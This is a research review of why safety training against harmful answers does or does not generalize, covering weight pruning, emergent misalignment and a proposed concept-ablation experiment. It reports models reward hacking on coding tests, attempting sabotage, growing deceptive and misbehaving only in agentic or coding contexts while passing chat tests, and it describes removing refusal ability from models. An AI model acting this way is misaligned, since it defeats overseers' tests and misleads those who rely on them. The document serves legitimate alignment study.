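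The problem in this case is that the model learns to imitate a short, uniform refusal, which it can do without working out why a request is harmful. Wang, Qin and colleagues addressed this by training the models to reason about safety before they answer, which cut the average across the four disguises to 16 percent in the 8B model and 15 percent in the 70B model. But circuit breakers did better in a comparison using Llama 3 8B Instruct. On persuasive prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 32 percent for the original model, 26 percent after training with reasoning and 4 percent with circuit breakers.

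### From chat to agentic tasks

Safety data can also cover too narrow a range of settings. The clearest case is Anthropic's November 2025 study of misalignment arising from reward hacking, which is closer to frontier practice than the experiments on small open models. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by getting software tests to pass without writing working code. Researchers taught a model about such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including attempting sabotage.

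The researchers then applied safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. The model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Anyone who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

A chat prompt gives a model little opportunity to sabotage code, so the penalty may have worked as designed on the behaviour that came up in training, but never been applied to the rest. If so, the fault lies in the choice of training prompts and in tests that share their format. More varied safety training reduced the gap, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable also reduced it by stopping the wider misbehaviour from developing, although the model still cheated.

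The result resembles the gap between chat and tool use in open models, where the link between recognizing harm and refusing weakened. The Anthropic model may have a different problem, because it misbehaved on its own, without a harmful request. If its safety training had strengthened only a link between harmful requests and refusals, a request for ordinary code would not have triggered that link.

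## Do different kinds of harm share one mechanism, and does training create it?

Safety training may miss some harmful answers because the model has no common mechanism behind all of them, or because it has one that training did not reach. Probes can't settle which explanation is right, because a model can represent harm without its safety training using that representation. Orgad and colleagues tested for a common mechanism by pruning, a form of ablation that sets chosen weights to zero. If deleting the weights behind malware instructions also stops hate speech, both kinds of harm depend on some of the same weights.

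### How the weights are scored

The method starts from the ordinary prediction loss on a harmful completion h to a prompt x. Each weight w gets a score:

score(w) = w × ∂L/∂w, with L = −log p(h | x)

Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by about −w × ∂L/∂w, which is minus the score. For example, a weight of 0.5 where the loss has a slope of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful completion less likely. A negative score therefore means that a weight supports harmful answers. The researchers left alone the weights with positive scores, which hold harmful answers back.

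They averaged the scores over 412 AdvBench requests. Each answer came from a copy of the same model that had lost its ability to refuse.

Many of the highest-ranked weights also matter for harmless tasks. The researchers therefore scored every weight again on answers to harmless Alpaca instructions, this time ignoring the sign because a weight with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping. They then deleted only the weights that ranked near the top for harm but not for harmless tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, they took the top 0.004 percent for harm and kept any weight in the top 0.07 percent for harmless instructions. They deleted between 0.0005 and 0.001 percent of each model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

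### What deleting them does

The main experiments used the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to how willingly and how specifically it gave harmful content. The table shows the average score, not the rate of harmful answers, before and after pruning for several classes of attack.

| Attack class | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
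|---|---|---|---|
| Manual attack, in ten languages | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Long-prompt attack | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Automated attack | 0.281 → 0.002 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

A pruned model might score low only because it refuses more, so the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse and forced the opening of each answer. Pruned models then often produced incoherent text, such as a single repeated letter, instead of a usable answer. Pruning only partly succeeded in this test, which is the hardest one. On harmful requests from a different dataset, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the two Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46 after pruning.

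Pruning left general ability mostly intact. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68 to 64 percent in Llama and from 69 to 65 percent in Qwen2.5 14B, and the largest losses were in following instructions. The damage was greater near harmful topics. Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless questions about money rose from 2.3 to 70.1 percent. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of these questions, but the 14B model apologized first 73 percent of the time. Some of the deleted weights had evidently been suppressing refusals.

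Two controls show that the choice of weights matters. Deleting random weights, matched to the top-ranked weights for harm in number, size and position in the network, changed almost nothing. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than deleting the top-ranked ones did, and the gap was wider in the Qwen models.

A third control shows that the method can't isolate every ability. When the researchers scored weights for factual knowledge instead, pruning them reduced trivia accuracy and harmful answers roughly in proportion. Unlike harmful answers, which depend partly on weights the model can do without, factual knowledge depends on weights the model also uses for much else.

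### From one kind of harm to another

For the cross-category test, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one kind of harm and tested the pruned model on another. Many requests belong to both kinds. For example, software that steals personal data is both malware and a privacy violation. The researchers removed such overlapping requests from both the scoring and test sets, using labels that a model assigned and they checked by hand. They skipped any pair of categories that left fewer than 50 examples for scoring.

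For almost every pair of harm types, deleting the weights behind one strongly reduced the other. For example, deleting the weights behind malware reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content, even when refusal was removed and the opening of the answer was forced. The weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for trivia questions.

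The first-order rule for transfer connects this result to penalties. Suppose a weight supports both malware and hate speech. Its score is negative for both, so in both cases the slope of log p(h | x) has the same sign as the weight. The product of the two slopes is then positive, so this weight adds to the dot product that makes a penalty on malware spread to hate speech. But the dot product sums over billions of weights, and pruning identifies at most 0.001% of them, so the overlap suggests the direction of transfer but not its size.

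Different kinds of harm might also share weights because the harmful answers have a similar form, rather than because the model has one concept of harm. All the answers used for scoring came from compliant copies of the models, so they probably had agreeable openings and numbered steps in common. Two features of the experiment count against this explanation. Sparing the weights for harmless instructions should have protected general list-writing, and hate speech and adult content don't normally come as steps. The trivia comparison does little to separate harm from form, because trivia answers differ from malware instructions in both. Harmless step-by-step instructions would have been a stricter comparison.

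The evidence comes from models with up to 32 billion parameters. Among Qwen2.5 models, harmful answers could not be separated from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters, could be separated with some loss of that ability at 7 billion, and were most separable at 14 and 32 billion. If that trend continued, frontier systems would have a more distinct mechanism, but the study did not test any.

### Recognizing harm without producing it

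The weights that produce harmful answers are mostly different from the weights a model uses to recognize harm. Pruning the first set left Llama able to identify essentially all harmful requests, and its explanations of why they were harmful scored 4.2 out of 5, down from 4.6. Qwen2.5 14B identified 90 percent, down from 99, and the score for its explanations fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

The researchers got these figures by starting the models' answers for them, because the pruned models almost always refused when asked to explain why a request was harmful. Llama also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, calling 32 percent of harmless requests harmful, up from 2 percent. So the pruned models could still recognize harm, but Llama's threshold for calling a request harmful had dropped.

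Refusal and harmful answers also differ in how widely they are spread across the model's layers. Deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the model. No comparably narrow band of layers reproduced the effect on harmful answers. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, though their result separates refusing from recognizing harm rather than from giving harmful answers.

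Orgad and colleagues claim that the pruned weights are necessary for harmful answers, not that they are sufficient. A model with only these weights would produce nothing, because a harmful answer also needs grammar, facts and whatever else an ordinary answer needs. Fine-tuning the pruned model on 30 harmful examples largely restored its harmful answers, although some of them looked like harmful instructions but had no usable content.

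### When the separation appears

Pretrained models show much less separation than their chat versions. Pruning cut the harmfulness score by 47.5 percent in pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and by 92.2 percent in the chat version, when answers had a forced opening and trivia accuracy could fall by at most 5 percentage points. The pretrained Qwen models already showed good separation, but they also refused often before any chat training, so their pretraining data probably contained examples of refusals.

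The published checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show at which training stage the separation develops. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness score that keeps the loss in trivia accuracy to at most 10 points.

| Checkpoint, in order of training | Forced opening | Forced opening, refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Long-context training | 77.6% | Not tested |
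| SFT | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After SFT, pruning reduced harmful answers mostly by strengthening refusals, which rose from 46 to 96 percent of answers. Most of the benefit disappeared when the model couldn't refuse. After DPO, pruning still removed nearly all harmful answers from a model that couldn't refuse. The contrast is smaller but still large when pruning can lower trivia accuracy by at most 5 points. Under that stricter limit, it removed 38.5 percent of harmful answers after SFT and 83.1 percent after DPO. The stricter limit is arguably fairer, since Olmo answered only about 44 percent of the trivia questions correctly to begin with.

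The weights that produce harmful completions are reorganized at DPO, the first stage that penalizes rejected answers. This is what we would expect if only a training signal that acts on harmful completions can reorganize those weights. Learning to imitate refusals would leave the weights unchanged and only add a refusal before the harmful answer. On this reading, the SFT result reflects shallow safety training.

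DPO gathered the weights behind harmful answers into a set that researchers could delete, but it did not make those answers any weaker once refusal was gone. With refusal removed and the opening forced, but before any pruning, the model's harmfulness score was 0.60 after SFT and 0.64 after DPO. If the penalty had suppressed harm through that set, independently of refusal, the score should have fallen without pruning.

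The order of the stages also confounds the comparison. Olmo went through SFT and then DPO, so the DPO checkpoint had more training than the SFT checkpoint as well as a different kind. Separation had already grown from 47 to 78 percent between pretraining and long-context training, before any chat training, so more SFT might have increased it further. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the reorganization may need prolonged optimization pressure rather than DPO in particular.

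The comparison between the two stages doesn't isolate the effect of penalizing harmful answers. The researchers describe DPO as training the model to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones, but preference data usually includes many pairs in which the rejected answer is merely less helpful. Even if every rejected answer were harmful, the comparison wouldn't isolate the penalty, because DPO also raises the probability of the preferred answer.

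Some evidence from models other than Olmo supports the same conclusion. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. With refusal removed, pruning at the strict limit cut its harmfulness score by only 12.2 percent. The cut was between 82 and 95 percent in Llama and the two larger Qwen models, whose developers gave them full safety training. This suggests that some kind of safety training is responsible for the difference, but it doesn't show which part of the training matters.

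Pace and colleagues followed Olmo's harmfulness directions through the same stages and found that, after pretraining, the directions shifted most during SFT and hardly at all during DPO. They measured how the model represents harmful prompts, while Orgad and colleagues measured which weights it needs to write harmful answers. The two results are compatible because DPO could change those weights without changing how the model represents harmful prompts. Orgad and colleagues ran the cross-category test only on finished chat models, so the Olmo sequence shows when harmful answers became separable from general ability, but not when different kinds of harm came to share weights.

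### Emergent misalignment: narrow harm that spreads

If penalizing one kind of harm can suppress others, then training a model to do one kind of harm might produce others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The training data contained nothing else, yet the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, some of which advocated eradicating humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as teaching material. The second control is more informative because the code was just as flawed and only its apparent purpose had changed.

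Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields had no such effect. The effect was just as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. This is evidence that the narrow training does not work only by wearing away earlier safety training.

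The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, to look for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Since the autoencoder learned the feature from pretraining text, the model probably had this representation before fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning seems to use a general mechanism that already exists, whereas in Olmo the separation of harmful answers developed during training.

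The effect extends to large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code lowered alignment scores in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters.

### Shared weights and shared attention heads

Orgad and colleagues applied their pruning method to emergent misalignment in the three main models, using harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each field they:

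1. fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples;
2. had it answer 1,000 further prompts from the same field and scored the weights on those answers;
3. deleted the highest-ranked weights, with the usual exceptions, from the original model;
4. fine-tuned the pruned model on the same 5,000 examples.

The pruned models learned the bad advice as well as the unpruned ones, but they gave fewer misaligned answers outside the field. Deleting random weights did not have this effect. In most cases, deleting the weights found in one field also reduced the spread of misalignment after fine-tuning in another, so the spread appears to depend partly on weights that all three fields share.

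Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared parts in Qwen2.5 3B after fine-tuning on the same three kinds of advice. They ranked attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, by how far each one moved the model's activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three fine-tuned models. When the researchers replaced each model's top five with the original model's versions, misaligned answers fell:

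| Field of the bad advice | Fine-tuned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads left most misaligned answers in the medical model but removed about three quarters of them in the other two. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. Haseeb and Tahir did not replace the three shared heads alone in this test, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from them.

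### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why a model that learns to give bad medical advice usually doesn't stay helpful on every other subject. According to *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), their answer is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights and is a more stable solution than misalignment limited to medical advice. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a similar argument, in which the general solution also reaches a lower loss and has more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text.

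The size of the weight change each feature requires affects which one training uses. Suppose training has to raise the score of bad medical answers by 10 units. The model has a general feature for bad advice, active at strength 1, and a feature for advice that is both bad and medical, active at strength 0.25. Using the general feature requires a weight change of 10, while using the narrow one requires 40. Gradient descent changes the weight on each feature in proportion to its strength, so it mostly increases the weight on the general feature. The medical data contains no good advice on other subjects, so nothing in it corrects this.

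Soligo, Turner and colleagues suppressed the spread of misalignment with an extra loss term that discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, but the general misalignment returned after a little training without the term. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, hoping that one would lead to a narrower solution. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. The search covered one model and one dataset, so it shows that the narrow solution is hard to reach by accident but doesn't rule out reaching it by other means.

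The choice of training data can make it easier for a model to learn only the narrow behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues mixed ordinary harmless examples into the harmful training data, choosing ones that misaligned models predicted much worse than an aligned model did. This largely prevented misalignment from spreading, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Harmless lists have a similar effect in the toy model of shared features, where they cancel the weight on list form.

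### How general is the result?

Broad misalignment affects some behaviours more than others. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They measured eight behaviours, excluding test questions from the same field as the training data. Deception rose in every model and was the most affected behaviour in nine of the 13 datasets, although the models were often deceptive before fine-tuning. Answers that could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons rose least.

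Two fine-tuned models with the same overall rate of misalignment could also behave quite differently. Among pairs with identical rates on the eight questions that most studies use, 68 percent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. A single general mechanism would probably produce more uniform profiles. These differences would fit better with shared weights combined with a different mixture of other influences for each dataset, and with the partly distinct harmfulness directions that probing studies found.

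The shift varied even more between models than between datasets, averaging 0.57 in Ministral 3 14B and almost zero in Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relation to model size. Part of Ministral's shift may be lost ability, since its scores on general tests fell by nearly 7 points. Qwen's near-zero shift may come from its unusual architecture, most of which was only partly changed by the fine-tuning method. Domingues and colleagues also regard the cause of emergent misalignment as contested, with explanations based on a persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process itself.

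The spread can also depend on surface cues. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful and harmless data. The models looked aligned on the usual questions, but gave misaligned answers to the same kind of question when the prompt placed them in a coding context. They did so more often when their training included more insecure code. The harmful behaviour went well beyond code, but a narrow set of cues triggered it.

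### Does a result about rewarding harm carry over to penalizing it?

Raising and lowering the probability of insecure code are steps in opposite directions along the same gradient. The first-order rule therefore suggests that if a small step that raises this probability makes malicious answers on other subjects more likely, an equal step that lowers it will make them less likely.

The symmetry holds only for small steps, and several things break it in practice. The first is the starting rate. If a safe model gives a malicious answer to a harmless question once in 10,000 times, a thousandfold increase raises the rate to about 10 percent, which is easy to detect. A thousandfold decrease lowers it to one in 10 million, which is too rare for tests to pick up. Emergent misalignment is easy to see partly because the rate of malicious answers starts near zero.

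The two kinds of training also differ in that rewarding bad advice specifies what the model should write, while a penalty specifies only what it should not. If the general feature is the easiest way to produce bad advice, the model will learn to use that feature. But any change that makes the harmful completion unlikely will satisfy a penalty, including a stock refusal or a different opening, and those may be easier to learn than weakening a general feature for harm. The argument that the general solution is easier to learn therefore doesn't automatically apply to penalties.

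Complying with a harmful request and volunteering harm in answer to a harmless one (emergent misalignment) seem to have largely different mechanisms. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights behind compliance, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally, and by much less than when they deleted the weights found for it directly. Evidence that emergent misalignment is general is therefore weak evidence about compliance, which is what most safety training penalizes.

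In the most relevant finding, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on harmless examples. About 200 were enough to suppress the misalignment completely, and examples unrelated to alignment also worked. So narrow training can spread good behaviour as well as bad. But the model was trained to imitate those examples, and it had been safe until shortly before, so its recovery doesn't show that penalizing harmful answers would generalize in the same way.

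## What experiment would separate the two explanations?

Emergent misalignment comes from training a model towards harm, so a direct test of the two explanations has to penalize harmful answers instead and trace how the penalty changes the model. A probe shows only that the model represents harm. Ablation after training shows what the trained model relies on, and transfer to held-out cases shows how far the effect generalizes, but none of these methods shows how the penalty produced the effect.

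Probing, ablation and transfer tests could all suggest that a penalty acted on a concept of harm when it did not. Suppose developers penalize car-theft instructions in a chat model that already refuses some harmful requests. A probe finds a harmfulness direction, but the model learned it in pretraining. Ablating that direction brings back answers about fraud because earlier safety training had tied refusals to it. The penalty also spreads from theft to fraud, but only because both kinds of answers are written as numbered steps. To find out whether the penalty spread through the concept, researchers have to remove the concept while the model is learning from the penalty and see whether the spread disappears.

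### Ten versions of one model

The experiment should start from a pretrained model, because in a chat model the penalty may only strengthen what earlier safety training left behind. The model also needs a harmfulness direction before the penalty is applied. It seems likely to have one, because directions from late in pretraining could already steer the finished Olmo 3 7B. The refusal direction also seems to be present early. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that a chat model's refusal direction is expressed similarly in its pretrained version. Olmo 3 is therefore a reasonable candidate, while the pretrained Qwen2.5 models are less suitable because they already refuse often. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless conversations would teach the model to answer requests, and every version in the experiment would start from this fine-tuned model.

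All the harmful training requests would concern car theft, in English, in ordinary chat. The researchers would train the model on them in three ways:

- **Imitated refusals:** SFT on a refusal to each request.
- **Penalty alone:** NPO on a harmful completion for each request, with no refusals.
- **Both:** the same refusals and the same penalty, much as in Safe Unlearning.

All versions would be trained on the same requests and the same harmless conversations, for the same number of steps. Comparing the first version with the third would isolate the penalty's effect. The comparison of SFT with ORPO could not do this because the ORPO models were trained on more safety examples. One model should write both the refusals and the harmful completions, so that they don't differ in style, and a judge should confirm that each rejected answer is harmful. The version with the penalty alone will probably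 answer harmful requests with nonsense, as models did when Zhang and colleagues left out the refusals. It is still worth training because it would show how far the penalty's effect spreads when the model has no example refusals to learn from.

The second factor is wording. In the uniform condition, every request follows one sentence template and every refusal opens with the same phrase, while in the varied condition both differ from example to example. Wording may affect how the model implements refusal as well as how widely refusal generalizes. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and linked repetitive refusal openings to refusal features concentrated in a few dimensions. Varied openings could spread those features out and make refusal harder to ablate.

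The third factor is the form of the harmful completions. In one condition, they all begin agreeably and continue in numbered steps. In the other, the same content appears as letters, dialogues, essays and lists. The harmless conversations must contain the same mixture of forms in both conditions, because harmless lists can cancel part of a penalty on lists.

Crossing the three factors gives 12 combinations but only 10 different models, because training on refusals alone uses no harmful completions, so their form can't vary.

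As in the running example, the tests would cover reworded and translated requests, fraud, harmless questions with similar words, and tool use. Half the fraud requests should call for steps and half for something else, such as a persuasive letter. For each harmful request, the researchers would record the harmful-answer rate and the log-probability of a fixed harmful answer, to detect partial effects. They would measure over-refusal at the same checkpoints, on both ordinary and alarming prompts. They would also pair each harmful tool task with a harmless one.

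### Removing the concept while the model learns

Suppose d̂ is the harmfulness direction scaled to length 1. Projecting it out of an activation a gives:

a′ = a − (a · d̂) d̂

In the earlier example with two-entry activations, the difference between the means was (3, 0), so d̂ is (1, 0). A harmful prompt at (5, 1) moves to (0, 1) and a harmless one at (1, 2) moves to (0, 2). Later layers can no longer use the first entry to tell them apart.

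In the toy model of shared features, doing this during training would keep the concept weight from changing, because the projection holds the concept feature's strength at zero. The researchers then switch the projection off and test the model as usual. The concept is available again, but the penalty has not changed how the model uses it, so any remaining transfer must have come through something else.

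An existing tool for this is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025. They found directions for unwanted concepts with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They projected the unwanted directions out during fine-tuning and evaluated the model without the projection. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* that using the PCA directions cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B.

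CAFT did less well in later tests. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other ways of stopping a model from learning an unwanted trait, across nine set-ups and five model families. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods, though the uncertainty was large. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used CAFT to remove the traces that narrow training leaves in a model's activations, and found that it reduced them only modestly.

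The closest precedent for the proposed step is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Before any harmful training, Nadaf extracted a small set of "persona" directions from Qwen2.5 14B by comparing its activations on identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and when it described the speaker as careful. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made 27.7 percent of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Projecting out the persona directions throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0.0 percent, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Projecting out the persona directions after fine-tuning removed only about a third of the misalignment. Ablating directions after training can therefore give a very different result from removing them during training.

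One objection to CAFT is that it removes the concept from the model entirely during training. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes acting on the weight gradients instead, which leaves the concept available. That would be a cleaner test of how the penalty acts, if it worked here. But when Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the weight gradients, misalignment was 26.6 percent, compared with 26.7 percent without the projection.

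These experiments show that researchers can block a direction during training and measure how that affects what spreads. A test of a penalty needs both steps, but none of these experiments penalized harmful answers.

### The mediated share

Let T be the transfer, meaning the fall in the harmful-answer rate on requests outside the training data. The mediated share is the part of that fall that depends on having the concept available during training:

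mediated share = 1 − T(concept removed) / T(ordinary)

In a hypothetical example, a model gives harmful answers to 60 percent of fraud requests before training penalizes it for giving car-theft instructions.

| Training | Harmful-answer rate afterwards | Transfer | Mediated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penalty | 10% | 50 points | |
| Penalty, harmfulness direction removed | 45% | 15 points | 1 − 15/50 = 0.70 |
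| Penalty, random direction removed | 12% | 48 points | 1 − 48/50 = 0.04 |

Removing the concept undoes 70 percent of the transfer, while removing a random direction undoes 4 percent, roughly what any interference with the activations would undo. Riché and colleagues use an equivalent formula, which they call suppression strength, to measure how far a method prevents a model from learning an unwanted trait.

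The share is noisy because it is a ratio. With 200 test requests, sampling error alone would make the 0.70 uncertain by about ±0.2. If ordinary training lowers the rate by only a few points, as it might with imitated refusals, the share means very little and the researchers should report the raw drops in the rate instead.

The mediated share also depends on the measure. Suppose again that the harmful answer starts 8 units ahead of the refusal. Ordinary training lowers its score by 10 units, so the model refuses. Training with the concept removed lowers it by 6, so the model still answers. The mediated share is then 1 if computed from the harmful-answer rate, but 1 − 6/10 = 0.40 if computed from the scores. The researchers should compute it from log-probabilities as well as rates.

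### Which results would favour which explanation

| Explanation | Ordinary transfer | Mediated share | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-level suppression | Wide in every version, including fraud letters | High, and near zero for a random direction | Little change |
| Surface-level suppression | Only where a test repeats the training wording or openings | Near zero | Rises on harmless questions with similar words |
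| Shared-form suppression | Wide for requests that call for steps, and mainly when the training answers share that form | Near zero | Small rise for harmless lists |
| Blanket caution | Wide everywhere | Near zero | Rises everywhere |

A high share would not by itself show that penalties have a special effect, because imitated refusals might spread through the same direction. The penalty matters if the version trained on both penalties and refusals transfers further than the version trained on refusals alone, and if the extra transfer disappears when the concept is removed.

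Some outcomes would be ambiguous. A share of 0.4 would probably mean that the penalty works partly through the concept, but it could also mean that the researchers had removed only part of the concept. A high share for fraud and a low share for tool use would suggest that the penalty works differently in the two settings. Wide transfer in every version with a low share throughout would be the hardest result to interpret. Neither wording nor form could easily explain it, so the most likely causes would be a badly chosen direction or another mechanism in the model that produces the same result.

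Over-refusal can also distort the share. While the projection is on, the model is less able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it may refuse more of both. The extra refusals lower the harmful-answer rate, which makes the share too low.

### Choosing the direction

The harmful and harmless prompts used to compute the direction have to match in wording and form. Otherwise the direction also encodes phrasing, and removing it would block surface-level learning too, which would inflate the share.

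The direction removed also has to be the harmfulness direction, not the refusal direction, which Zhao and colleagues found to be largely separate. Removing the refusal direction would make refusals harder to learn in every version, whatever the penalty acted on. Because the penalty applies to completions, the researchers should compute a second harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless answers and remove both harmfulness directions.

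Two directions may still be too few. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that other researchers dispute whether even refusal has a single direction. Some describe a cone of directions, and others a more distributed representation. The paper also recommends checking whether a direction still controls refusal after further training. A simple check here is to train a new probe on the projected activations. If the probe can still separate matched harmful and harmless prompts, the model probably can too, and the researchers need to remove more.

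Setting the component along a direction to zero can itself disrupt the model. According to *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), the component along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B is not near zero on harmless prompts, so zeroing it can push activations outside their normal range and doesn't necessarily stop the model from refusing. Replacing the component with its average on harmless prompts would be less disruptive. In the two-entry example, that average is 1, so the harmful prompt at (5, 1) would move to (1, 1).

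The random control has a related weakness: Nadaf's random directions matched the persona directions in number and layer, but not in how much of the activation they accounted for. A random direction accounts for almost none of it, so removing one will have little effect. A better control would be a direction that represents something else, such as formality, and along which activations vary about as much as they do along the harmfulness direction.

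### When the model finds another route, or learns nothing

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified 20 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then added a loss term to discourage fine-tuning from strengthening them. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, emergent misalignment fell by 93 percent, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour almost as well. Blocking random features had little or no effect on misalignment. But when training went on for more epochs, the misalignment came back. Replacing the activations at the blocked layer with those of the original model removed it again, so the returning misalignment arose at that layer or earlier, probably through features outside the blocked set.

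The same thing could happen with a penalty, and the toy model shows how badly it could distort the share. With 100 training prompts whose harmful answers share a form, ordinary training lowered the score on a new request for numbered steps by 200 units, half through the concept and half through the form. If the concept is removed and training runs for the same number of steps, the score falls by 100 units and the mediated share is 0.5. If training instead continues until scores on the training prompts have fallen as far as they did before, it acts almost entirely through the form, the score on the new request falls by 196 units, and the share drops to 0.02. The share for a request for a persuasive letter is 1 in both cases, because the form feature isn't active there.

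So a low share shows only that the model can do without the concept, not that it usually does. The researchers should compute the share early in training as well as at the end, and trust it most on tests that differ from the training data in both wording and form.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect such detours in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They randomly ablated the refusal direction at different layers and tokens while fine-tuning models on refusals, so the models had to learn to refuse without it. This cut attack success rates by about 95 percent across four open model families, including under kinds of attack absent from training. The models were trained to imitate refusals, with no penalty for harmful answers, and the ablated direction was for refusal rather than harmfulness. Still, a model that can learn broad refusal without its main refusal direction might also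 learn it without its harmfulness direction, and a low share would not then be evidence of surface-level learning.

Researchers also can't avoid the problem by pushing activations away from harm instead of removing the direction. Drake and Eberstadt tried that with a misalignment direction while fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 percent, while random directions caused no rise. They attribute the increase to training overcompensating for the push.

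The opposite failure is that the model learns nothing. Riché and colleagues point out that setting the learning rate to zero would also prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf's result has this problem because the projection that removed all the misalignment on unrelated questions also cut the rate of narrow bad advice from 90 percent to zero. The mediated share would be 1.00, but we could infer little about the route from it.

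The check is to report the effect on the training requests alongside the share. To continue the invented example, suppose ordinary training lowers the harmful-answer rate on car-theft requests from 60 to 5 percent. If the rate falls to 8 percent with the concept removed, the model has learned the penalty but has not generalized it to other kinds of requests, and the 0.70 can be taken at face value. If the rate falls only to 50 percent, removing the concept has mostly blocked training.

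### Judges and model size

A judge that looks for stock phrases would favour imitated refusals. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026), for example, counts any answer that contains "i apologize", "i cannot" or one of eight similar strings as a refusal. The model trained on the penalty alone may answer with nonsense, which contains no stock phrase and would count as harmful. An apology followed by the harmful instructions would count as safe.

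The judge should instead score what the answer contains, as Orgad and colleagues did. People should also read a sample of answers from each version. Incoherent answers should have their own category, since few developers would want a model made safe by producing gibberish on fraud requests.

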